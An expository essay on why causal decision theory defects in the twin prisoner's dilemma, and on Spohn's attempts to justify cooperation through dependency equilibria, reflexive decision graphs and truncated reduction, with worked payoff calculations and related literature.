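# Causal accounts of cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma: dependency equilibria, reflexive decision graphs and ratifiability

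## Why causal decision theory defects against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells the usual story, in which two accomplices must each decide whether to confess, and confessing means defecting. The twin prisoner's dilemma is the same game, played once, between a person and a copy of her. Each knows that the other is a copy and reasons the same way.

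The twin case is awkward for causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge an act by its expected effects. Nothing the player does affects what the copy does, so under this theory she should defect. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, and both get less than if they had cooperated. A few authors, above all the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, have tried to show that cooperation can be rational here even on a causal view of decision.

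### The payoffs

The table uses the same numbers as Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*. The player's own payoff comes first in each cell, the copy's second.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs measure everything the player cares about, including any affection she has for her copy, so that affection gives her no additional reason to cooperate.

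If the copy cooperates, the player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the copy defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection gains her exactly 1 either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. All four payoffs can also be read as the sum of two separate prizes, 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 if she herself defects. She has causal control over only the smaller prize.

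Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, in which neither player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy. A strategy may be a single act or a mixture that gives each act some probability. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting alone. No pair that includes a mixture is an equilibrium either, because a player who cooperates with some probability would do better by always defecting, whatever the other does.

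### Two ways to calculate

The main rival to causal decision theory is evidential decision theory, according to which an agent should judge an act by how good she expects the outcome to be, given that she performs it. She should therefore maximise conditional expected utility, which is the average payoff of an act, weighted by the probabilities of the other events given that act.

Let *a* be the probability that the copy does whatever the player does. If she cooperates, she gets 2 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise, which averages 2*a*. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability *a* and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2*a*. Cooperation therefore has the higher average when *a* exceeds 3/4. With a perfect copy (*a* = 1), cooperation averages 2 and defection 1. At *a* = 0.9, the averages are 1.8 for cooperation and 1.2 for defection. At *a* = 0.5, when the copy is equally likely to match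 her or not, they are 1 for cooperation and 2 for defection.

A causal theorist evaluates both acts using the same probability, *q*, that the copy cooperates, because neither act can change it. Cooperating is worth 2*q*, and defecting is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *q*, so it doesn't matter how confident she is that the copy will cooperate, or why.

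The two theories disagree most when the copy is perfect. Suppose the player is certain of a match but has no idea what either of them will do, so that *q* is one half. The causal calculation then gives 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. But she is certain to get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so the causal figures would be the wrong way round as forecasts. A causal theorist can reply that they are meant to compare what each act would add to a situation that is already settled, and that defecting adds 1 more than cooperating.

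### The dilemma as a double Newcomb problem

Philosophers had already met this clash in Newcomb's problem. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem* describes an agent who can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Yesterday, a very reliable predictor predicted her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 in either case. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always find the million.

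Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the dilemma has the payoff structure of a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem, in which the assumption of predictability applies to both players instead of one. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may also take a thousand, and she gets a million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave it. Lewis argues that the prediction need not come first, so long as the agent cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that some process takes place that could have served as the basis for one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her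 situation and watch what it does, and the most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice. The other prisoner therefore takes the predictor's role, and since this holds for each of them, the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side".

Lewis shows that his two conceptions of rationality can disagree even when the partner is a poor replica of the agent, as an ordinary partner is. Let *r* be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The two conceptions disagree when the agent's estimate of the replica's reliability, averaged over her two possible acts, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With Lewis's dollar amounts that is 0.5005, barely better than chance. With the standard payoffs, the prize for defecting is 1 and the prize that depends on the other player is 2, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. A copy easily exceeds this threshold, but it is much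 less clear how alike two strangers would have to be to reach it, and the answer depends heavily on the stakes.

Lewis defects, however alike the partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. Whether one partner is betrayed doesn't depend on what he does, and he is better off defecting either way. Others have argued from the same likeness that one should cooperate. Leslie (1991), building on Lewis's paper, imagined a double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. He called throwing his own stone "quasi-causing" the double's throw. He granted that this is not true causation, but thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Lewis would presumably accept the guarantee but deny that it gives anyone a reason to act.

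A common objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Lewis later replied that the riches "were reserved for the irrational", a line Spohn quotes in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Lewis's reply fits Newcomb's problem better than the twin case. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills boxes for people who will leave money behind, but in the twin case nobody rewards a bad decision. The cooperator does well only because her partner also cooperates, and her partner does so because the two are alike.

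Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or were not familiar enough with it to answer. Of the other 1,071, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, and most of the rest gave some other answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports a wider gap among 48 decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one. The question was only about Newcomb's problem, and some two-boxers may feel differently about a copy of themselves. If Lewis is right, they should treat the two cases alike.

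### Correlation without influence

The copy's act can go along with the player's, even if neither affects the other, because an earlier event can cause both. This standard explanation comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the general form: if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both.

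Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Learning that the leading man is ill raises the probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to about 43%, though he has not infected her.

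The common cause also explains the correlation. The leading lady's probability of being ill is 0.8 if the food was bad and 0.1 if it was good, whether or not the leading man is ill. Reichenbach called this screening off. A fact screens off two variables from each other if, once we know the fact, learning the value of one variable doesn't change the probabilities for the other.

The principle has disputed exceptions, most famously in quantum mechanics, but the twin case does not depend on them. The copying is a common cause, and it gives the two players the same make-up. Screening off, however, is a problem for anyone who wants to cooperate on these grounds. Suppose copying produces trusting pairs and wary pairs equally often. Each member of a trusting pair cooperates with probability 0.95, each member of a wary pair with probability 0.05, and within a pair the two acts are otherwise independent.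 A player who does not know which kind she is should expect a match with probability 0.905, well above 3/4, and cooperating has the higher conditional expected utility, by 1.81 to 1.19. If she then learns that she is the trusting kind, the copy cooperates with probability 0.95 whatever she does, and defecting is better by 2.9 to 1.9. Knowing the common cause removes the evidential case for cooperation, and people usually know something about their own beliefs and inclinations.

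Two acts can be causally independent without being probabilistically independent, but game theorists have mostly failed to distinguish the two. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno considers a player who cooperates because she believes that her opponent will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Her choice is the best one given her beliefs, so anyone who calls her irrational has to find fault with the beliefs. Critics reply that she must believe she has an influence over her opponent that she lacks. In Bonanno's formulation, they would require her to consider the same acts of her opponent possible whichever act she supposes herself to perform. A player who is sure that her copy will cooperate would then have to believe that it would cooperate even if she defected.

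Spohn once held much the same view. In his paper on the iterated dilemma, he argued that if a player's probability for the other's cooperation varied with her own act, she would have to believe that she influences him, which the set-up of the game rules out. He had defended two-boxing since 1978. He had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), arguing that an apparent dependence between two acts may only mean that they have a common cause. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus call the step from causal to probabilistic independence "generally a fallacy".

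Spohn and colleagues take up an objection that a causal theorist is bound to make. Standard causal models treat a choice as an intervention from outside, so the modeller deletes every arrow that leads into it. An act without causes cannot share a cause with anything else, so it can be evidence only for its own effects. One player's choice is then no evidence about the other's. Spohn and colleagues answer that decision theorists themselves must regard an act as the product of the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the two players' mental states have plenty of time to interact before either player acts. In the original story, for example, the two prisoners have a long history of committing crimes together.

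The twin case hardly needs the criminal career as a common cause, because the copying already supplies one. The reply leaves open whether a player who is still deliberating may regard her own act as an effect of that cause or must regard it as free of all causes. Causal theorists who delete the arrows into the act accept that choices have causes, but hold that those causes don't belong in the calculation.

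### The mirror argument

A shorter argument for cooperation seems to bypass causation altogether. Lawrence Davis proposed it in 1977, and Roy Sorensen named its premise the "mirror principle" in 1985. According to this principle, two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice unless they choose at random. The twins meet this condition and know it, so they can rule out the two cells of the table in which their acts differ. In the remaining cells, each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both should cooperate.

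Spohn accepts the conclusion but finds the argument "too quick". The mirror principle guarantees that the twins choose alike but not which choice they make, so mutual defection satisfies it as well as mutual cooperation does. In the earlier paper he argued that if accepting the principle means ignoring or denying that the acts are causally independent, the argument amounts to evidential decision theory. If it does not, the principle is incomplete, because it doesn't explain how rational agents get from their evidence and preferences to a choice. If they use standard game theory, each twin will expect the other to defect, and both will be right. Davis has in effect assumed the theory of rationality that he needed to supply. Spohn adds that the principle is hard to apply when the two players' situations differ.

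Lewis allows the partners to be certain that they will decide alike, which is all the mirror principle could give them, and he still defects. He and Davis disagree about how to treat a cell of the payoff matrix that one is sure will not come about. Davis drops it from the deliberation, while Lewis keeps it because it describes what would happen if one did otherwise, which is what a causal theorist wants to know about an act.

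A causal theorist might accept this conclusion, as Lewis does. Spohn rejects it because of what happens in the repeated game. If two players know that they will meet a fixed number of times, defection is the only rational act in the last round. Cooperating in the round before therefore cannot bring about cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fully rational players with common knowledge thus defect in every round, however many there are. Spohn regards this as "an outright refutation" of the underlying theory of rationality, and he came to think that the repair has to start with the single round.

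A causal theorist who wants to cooperate must therefore accept that her act has no influence on the copy, yet find a reason within a causal theory to let the probability of the copy's act vary with her own. The natural place to look is the common cause of the two acts. She then has to explain what that cause is, and why knowing her own mind does not screen off the copy's act from hers. She also needs a theory of rational choice from which cooperation follows, since a guarantee that the twins will match is also met if both defect.

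## Dependency equilibria: cooperation as an equilibrium of correlated beliefs

Spohn's theory of rational choice for the twin case starts from a new kind of equilibrium, the dependency equilibrium, in which each player expects the other's act to vary with her own. This looks like a causal loop unless the two acts have a common cause. In his 2007 paper, Spohn recalled having the idea 24 years earlier and putting it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense".

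### Two tests for correlated acts

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are probabilistically independent. The game theorist Robert Aumann dropped that assumption in 1974, when he introduced the correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a pair of acts from a joint distribution that both players know, and tells each player only her own act. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, after hearing her act, can expect to gain by choosing a different one.

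Such a mediator can raise both players' expected payoffs. In the game of Hawk and Dove, two players each press a claim or yield. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one presses, she gets 7 and the other gets 2, and if both press, they get nothing. Suppose the mediator tells both to yield with probability 1/2, and otherwise picks one of them at random to press while the other yields. A player who hears "yield" infers that the other will yield with probability 2/3, so she expects 14/3 whether she obeys or presses. A player who hears "press" knows that the other will yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. Neither player can gain by disobeying, and each expects 5.25 overall, compared with about 4.67 in the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium.

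In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cannot make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose she tosses a coin and tells both players to cooperate if it lands heads and to defect if it lands tails. A player who hears "cooperate" knows that the other has heard the same. If the other obeys, this player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so she defects. Since defection is better by 1 for any fixed belief about the other player, no correlated equilibrium gives cooperation a positive probability.

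Spohn changed the comparison. Write *u*(*a*, *b*) for a player's payoff when she does *a* and the other does *b*, and *p*(*b* | *a*) for the probability of *b* given *a*. Both definitions apply to every act *a* that has positive probability and every alternative *a*′, and the same must hold for the other player:

- **Correlated equilibrium:** Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*′, *b*)
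- **Dependency equilibrium:** Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*′) *u*(*a*′, *b*)

The sums run over the other player's acts. Spohn and colleagues point out that the formulas differ by a single prime. In the first, a player who considers switching to *a*′ keeps the beliefs she formed on being told to do *a*, while in the second she uses the beliefs that go with *a*′. A dependency equilibrium is thus a joint distribution in which every act with positive probability has maximal conditional expected utility.

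The coin toss fails this second test too, for a different reason. A player expects 2 given that she cooperates and 1 given that she defects. Defection is the worse act but has probability 1/2, so the distribution is not a dependency equilibrium. Perfect correlation is therefore not enough. Either the players must be certain to do the better act, or the correlation must be just weak enough to make the two acts equally good.

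When the acts are independent, the beliefs that go with *a* and *a*′ are the same, and both definitions reduce to that of a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the second definition uses the quantity that evidential decision theory maximises. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge the match but decline to side with either decision theory, because they think they have a causal explanation of the correlated beliefs.

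### Beliefs about acts that nobody will perform

Suppose both players are certain to cooperate. To test whether this is an equilibrium, we need to know what a player would expect the other to do if she defected. But the probability of the other's act given her defection is undefined, because her defection has probability zero.

Spohn solves this by approaching the distribution through a sequence of others that give every outcome positive probability, so all the conditional probabilities exist. The original distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for at least one such sequence, every act with positive probability in the original distribution does at least as well in the limit as any alternative.

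Whether cooperation passes the test depends on the choice of sequence. If each player defects by accident with a small probability *ε*, independently of the other, a player who defects still expects the other to cooperate. As *ε* shrinks, the value of defecting tends to 3 and the value of cooperating tends to 2, so cooperation fails. Suppose instead that both defect together with probability *ε*, and that each of the two outcomes in which only one defects has the much smaller probability *ε*². A player who defects can then be almost sure that the other defects too, so the value of defecting tends to 1. The value of cooperating still tends to 2, so cooperation passes.

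Both sequences converge to the same distribution, in which mutual cooperation is certain. The correlation remains only in what a player would believe if she did something she is certain not to do. Spohn and colleagues show that the limits can be replaced by fallback beliefs, which a player adopts if an event she gave probability zero happens. A causal theorist also needs beliefs about rejected acts, but she would say that the other player's act would not change.

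### The equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma

With the standard payoffs, the game has two families of dependency equilibria. In the symmetric family, each player cooperates with the same probability *x*, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | *x*(1 + *x*)/2 | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 |
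| **Player defects** | *x*(1 − *x*)/2 | (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/2 |

Given that a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2, so her expected payoff is 1 + *x*. Given that she defects, the other cooperates with probability *x*/2, so her expected payoff is 3*x*/2 + (1 − *x*/2), which is also 1 + *x*. She may choose either act because their expected payoffs are equal.

At *x* = 1/2, both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the other two outcomes has probability 1/8. Either act has an expected payoff of 1.5. The endpoints of the family are mutual defection at *x* = 0, with a payoff of 1 each, and mutual cooperation at *x* = 1, with a payoff of 2 each. Every equilibrium in between is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium.

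The asymmetric family depends on a number *t* between −1/3 and 1/3. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection each have probability 3(1 − *t*²)/8. The probability that only the first player defects is (1 + *t*)(1 + 3*t*)/8, and the probability that only the second does is (1 − *t*)(1 − 3*t*)/8. The first player's payoff is 3(1 + *t*)/2 and the second's is 3(1 − *t*)/2, so changing *t* to raise one payoff lowers the other by the same amount. The two families meet at *t* = 0, which gives the same distribution as *x* = 1/2 in the other family.

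These formulas hold only for the standard payoffs, but Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025) state in *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory* that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in every symmetric prisoner's dilemma. They also state that every such game has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than mutual defection.

### When the opponent is a copy

The payoff table alone allows cooperation, defection and much in between. To see what the twins' similarity adds, let *q* be the probability that the copy cooperates if the player does, and *r* the probability that it defects if she does. Cooperating is worth 2*q*, and defecting is worth 3(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 3 − 2*r*. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when *q* + *r* is at least 3/2. If the acts are independent, *q* + *r* is 1 and defection is better. Along the whole symmetric family, *q* + *r*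 is exactly 3/2, so the two acts tie.

In mutual defection, the player is certain to get 1. For this to be an equilibrium, she must expect no more than 1 from cooperating, so *q* can be at most 1/2, which means she must believe that if she cooperated, her copy would be at least as likely to defect as to cooperate. She can't believe this about an exact copy, for which *q* is 1. The intermediate equilibria are also ruled out, because in each of them the players sometimes act differently. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium left, since it requires only that *r* be at least 1/2, and *r* is 1 for an exact copy.

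This framework has a slightly odd consequence for imperfect copies. Suppose the player thinks that the copy will match her with probability 0.9, whichever act she chooses, so that cooperating is better. If the copy is in the same position and also does only what is best, it will certainly cooperate, so *q* must rise to 1. Only *r*, her belief about what would happen if she defected, can remain at 0.9.

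The derivation assumes that *q* and *r* are both 1. This assumption comes from the description of the twins, not from the concept of dependency equilibrium, and mutual defection remains a dependency equilibrium for players with other beliefs. Given the assumption, comparing 2 with 1 is enough to recommend cooperation, without any equilibrium concept. The equilibrium adds a check that the beliefs of both players fit together. Spohn and colleagues prove that if the players know each other's joint distribution, and know that each maximises conditional expected utility, the distribution must be a dependency equilibrium. They call the proof as trivial as the corresponding one for Nash equilibria. The proof goes further than the mirror argument because it includes a rule of choice, but a causal theorist who rejects that rule will not accept the result.

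Only some common causes can justify the rule. Spohn and colleagues accept that if players merely respond to private signals, as with Aumann's mediator, only correlated equilibria result. A player who knows her own signal regards the other player's action as independent of her response to that signal. The correlation must instead connect the players' whole states of mind, and Spohn tries to explain how with his reflexive decision theory.

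### How much the concept allows

Most of the general results come from a manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, submitted to *Theoretical Economics*. Their main theorem is that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. In the proof, the players are certain of the better outcome, and anyone who departs from it expects what she would have expected in the old equilibrium, so departing cannot make her better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the old equilibrium can be mutual defection, so a player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too.

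Spohn and colleagues conclude that individual rationality need never prevent an outcome that is good for everyone. The theorem applies to strangers as well as copies, if they have the right fallback beliefs. That generality is also a weakness, because the proof assumes whatever fallback beliefs will support the outcome, without showing why anyone should hold them.

Payoffs in a dependency equilibrium also have a lower limit. No player's expected payoff can be below her security level, which is the most she can guarantee herself with a single act, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1, since defecting always yields at least that much. If one player is certain to cooperate and the other is certain to defect, the cooperator gets 0, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. The same limit explains why the asymmetric family stops where one player's payoff has fallen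 to 1.

Between these limits the concept is very permissive, as the Hi-Lo game shows. Two players with the same interests each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Suppose each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does. Then both acts are worth 0 to her, so both are optimal, and any mixture of the two mismatched outcomes is a dependency equilibrium, even though it gives both players nothing.

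Spohn and colleagues mention two rules that could remove such cases but adopt neither. The first would admit only strict equilibria, in which every alternative is worse. This would remove the mismatches in Hi-Lo but not mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which is strict whenever *q* is below 1/2. The second would admit only Pareto-optimal equilibria, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. Under this rule, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma becomes, in their words, "a rational necessity".

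The second rule would recommend cooperation to everyone, whether or not they are copies, and it gives no guidance when several equilibria are Pareto-optimal. Spohn and colleagues note that in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, every division would be a dependency equilibrium. Exact copies need neither rule. They cannot mismatch in Hi-Lo, so only two outcomes remain, and both players prefer the one where they choose high.

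Players might also reach an equilibrium by deliberating. Spohn and colleagues adapt a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a player starts with provisional beliefs about everyone's acts, including her own, and gradually moves probability towards the acts that look best. They study three such procedures and prove that each can settle only at dependency equilibria. None is certain to settle, and two can gradually weaken the correlation the player began with. The third preserves it better by moving probability towards pairs of acts in which each act is best for its player.

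Under this third procedure, deliberation leads to cooperation only if the player already thinks that she and the other player are sufficiently alike. Suppose she begins by thinking that each act is equally likely and that the other will match her with probability 0.9. Cooperation looks better, and she moves towards certain mutual cooperation. If the probability of a match is only 0.6, defection looks better at first, by 1.8 to 1.2. But as she moves probability towards mutual defection, she also becomes surer that a defector will meet another defector, and the value of defecting falls. If her steps are small, she stops when both acts are worth 1.2, at the member of the symmetric family with *x* = 0.2.

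### Later work

Dependency equilibria are harder to compute than Nash equilibria. Even two-player games lead to quadratic equations, and Spohn complained that "all linear ease is lost". In *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) responded by using algebraic geometry, which studies the shapes that polynomial equations define. They found that the equations for a typical game with two players and two acts each define an elliptic curve, which is smooth. Such a game usually has only a few Nash equilibria but can have a continuous range of dependency equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma is exceptional because its curve breaks into two pieces, which contain the two families.

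Portakal and Sturmfels left out distributions that give some outcome probability zero, including the one in which both players are certain to cooperate. *Dependency Equilibria: Boundary Cases and Their Real Algebraic Geometry* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) covers these cases. Its definition requires all of a player's acts to be equally good in the limit, whereas Spohn's requires only that the acts with positive probability be at least as good as the rest. Mutual cooperation still qualifies, but only if *r* tends to 1/2, so that defecting is also worth 2. Spohn's definition allows *r* to be 1, as it must be for exact copies. Portakal and Windisch also allow sequences of complex numbers that are not probabilities, and so they count outcomes in which only one player cooperates as equilibria, which Spohn's security-level result excludes. Their definition suits the geometry, but Spohn's better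 describes what a rational player could believe.

With more than two players, some players' choices may be correlated while others are independent. *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games* (Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz, 2025) represents this with a graph whose links show which players may depend on each other. The resulting equilibria lie between Nash and dependency equilibria. The graph adds nothing for twins, since two players are either linked or not.

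In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) extended the concept to Bayesian games, in which players are uncertain about each other's values and options, and to acts that vary continuously, such as how much to invest. He studied agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but whose choices are evidence about each other's choices. He proved a counterpart of Spohn's result, showing that any outcome that is better than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. Since this leaves many candidates, he drew on bargaining theory to suggest that the agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains.

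Some people who use this mathematics do not think it describes rational choice. In 2015 the economists Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami proposed a "consistent evidential equilibrium", which Spohn and colleagues say is the same as their dependency equilibrium in two-player games, apart from a technical difference over mixed strategies. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami regard a player's habit of treating her own act as evidence about others as a mental shortcut for dealing with uncertainty. Older economic models of duopoly used a similar idea, in which each of two firms expects its rival to respond to its decision within the same period. The usual objection was that firms deciding simultaneously cannot respond to each other. Spohn hopes that his causal account will answer this objection for dependency equilibria, but he leaves open whether it would also answer it for the duopoly models.

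*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of artificial agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If such an agent finds that it resembles others, for instance because they share a base model, it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. Partly inspired by Spohn's dependency equilibria, Meulemans and colleagues define "embedded equilibria" for these agents and argue that an agent facing an identical copy is justified in cooperating. They also prove that if the agents' beliefs do not rule out the true state of affairs, the agents converge to approximate subjective equilibria, in which each responds best to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly adopt evidential reasoning, whereas Spohn also wants to persuade causal theorists.

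## Reflexive decision graphs: the decision as a common cause

A causal theorist will accept correlated beliefs only if she can see what common cause produces the correlation and why it should matter to her choice. Spohn proposes that the common cause is the decision itself. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argued that a decision can have effects besides the act it leads to, and that a causal theorist should count those effects when she decides.

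### Acts with causes

In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends directly on the first. An ordinary decision graph, like other standard causal models, has no arrows into an act the agent has yet to choose. Spohn derives this rule from his 1977 principle that an agent has no use for probabilities of the acts she is choosing between. A variable with causes needs a probability given those causes, so an act without probabilities can't have any causes in the graph.

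Yet people predict their own acts. Someone can be sure that she will brush her teeth tonight, and if brushing is a rational act, her prediction rests on what she expects to believe and want at bedtime. Spohn therefore adds a third kind of node, alongside those for acts and for events outside the agent's control. A decision node represents the agent's whole decision situation, which includes her beliefs, her desires and the intention she forms, but not the act itself. A graph that contains decision nodes is called a reflexive decision graph.

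Each act in a reflexive graph has exactly one direct cause, a decision node, but a decision node can have several effects. Some may be further acts, since people often decide on a whole course of action at once. Others may be gestures or facial expressions, from which other people read our intentions. Spohn says his entire argument "stands and falls" with the possibility of such side effects.

### The toxin puzzle

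Spohn starts with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers a person $10,000 if, by midnight, she forms the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours and do no lasting harm. A brain scanner reads her intention, and the money depends only on the scan, not on whether she drinks.

By noon, then, she has nothing to gain from drinking. If she foresees this in the evening, it seems she cannot intend to drink, and she loses the money. An ordinary decision graph supports this conclusion because it has no arrow between the drinking and the scan.

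According to Spohn, the reflexive graph depends on when she decides. If she decides at noon, her decision affects only whether she drinks, and she should refuse. If she decides before midnight, her decision affects both the scan and whether she drinks. If she would pay $500 to avoid the illness, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to is worth nothing, so she decides to drink. The next day she drinks without reconsidering. Every arrow in this graph runs forward in time, and the reasoning is causal throughout.

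### Newcomb's problem and the hidden cause

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the agent decides before the predictor makes his prediction, her decision can influence both the prediction and her act. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, deciding on one box is worth $950,000 on average and deciding on both is worth $51,000. In 2003, Spohn claimed only that an agent may see her situation this way, because nobody knows how the predictor works. By 2012, he was telling causal decision theorists to take one box.

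Ellery Eells put the agent's decision into the graph before Spohn did, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), but reached the opposite conclusion. In his graph, an unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision influences only the act. When the agent acts, she knows her own beliefs and desires. That knowledge screens off her act from the unknown factor, just as it did for the player who learned that she was the trusting kind. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000. Spohn accepts this reasoning for Eells's graph, but he thinks the common cause is the decision itself rather than an earlier factor.

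Self-knowledge seems to create the same problem for Spohn's own graph. Once the agent knows that she has decided on one box, her act gives her no further information about the prediction, and the second box would still add $1,000. In the 2003 paper, Spohn replies by distinguishing the expected utility of a decision from that of an act. When maximising one would lead to a different choice from maximising the other, he holds that it is rational to maximise only the expected utility of the decision. A causal theorist who disagrees will take both boxes even if she accepts every arrow in his graph.

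### Removing the decision node

At the moment of decision, a reflexive graph describes an agent who knows what her decision is, so the decision has probability 1. To recover a model that she could use to choose, Spohn removes the present decision node by a procedure he calls truncated reduction:

1. Keep every arrow that does not touch the decision node.
2. Draw an arrow from each cause of the decision to each of its effects.
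3. Draw an arrow from each act that the decision governs to each of the decision's other effects, even those that happen before the act.
4. Delete every arrow that leads into those acts.

In Newcomb's problem, the procedure leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first. When a variable is removed from a causal graph, a new arrow between two others can mean that the removed variable influenced both, rather than that one caused the other. Here the removed variable is the decision, which influences both the act and the prediction in the full graph. Spohn calls the result a "shadow arrow". An agent who applies the usual rule of maximising conditional expected utility to the reduced graph takes one box.

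The third step produces this result. Spohn's general method for removing a common cause is to draw an arrow from the cause's earlier effect to its later one. In Newcomb's problem that arrow would run from the prediction to the act, the fourth step would delete it, and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn objects that this would treat the decision's side effects differently depending on whether they came before or after the act, although the timing is irrelevant to the causal structure.

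That is a good reason to treat all the side effects alike, but a two-boxer could also treat them alike by drawing all the arrows into the act and then deleting them. Spohn draws them the other way because he wants to preserve the information about the common cause. In doing so, he already assumes that the decision's side effects should count.

### When the copy is made

The same definitions imply a verdict on the twin prisoner's dilemma. The player does not control her copy's decision or act, so both belong in her graph as ordinary events. Let *D* and *A* be her decision and act, *D*′ and *A*′ the copy's, and *X* the twins' shared make-up.

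| Time of copying | Reflexive graph | After truncated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| After she decides | *D* → *A* and *D* → *D*′ → *A*′ | *A* → *D*′ → *A*′ |
| Before she decides | *X* → *D* → *A* and *X* → *D*′ → *A*′ | *X* → *D*′ → *A*′, with *A* unconnected |

If the copying happens after she decides, the copy inherits her decision. Removing *D* leaves a path of arrows from her act to the copy's, so with a perfect copy, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. For an imperfect copy, the earlier threshold of 3/4 still applies. The same holds if her decision influences the copy in another way, for example if the copy reads it in her face before they part.

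If the copying happens first and the twins then decide separately, the only effect of her decision is her own act. There is then nothing to connect in the third step, and the fourth step deletes the arrow from *X* to *A* that was drawn in the second. Defecting is better by 1, as in the ordinary causal calculation. The resulting graph is the same as Eells's, with the copy in place of the predictor.

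She should defect in this second case even if the twins are certain to match. Two pairs of twins could be equally alike and equally sure of it, yet one pair should cooperate and the other defect, only because the copying took place at different times. This will seem arbitrary to anyone who thinks likeness is what matters, but a causal theorist has less reason to object, because the decision affects the copy only in the first pair.

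Even after late copying, both players cooperate only if neither reconsiders. A copy that wakes up and reconsiders makes a new decision, which affects only its own act, so it should defect. The same is true of the original if it reconsiders after the copying.

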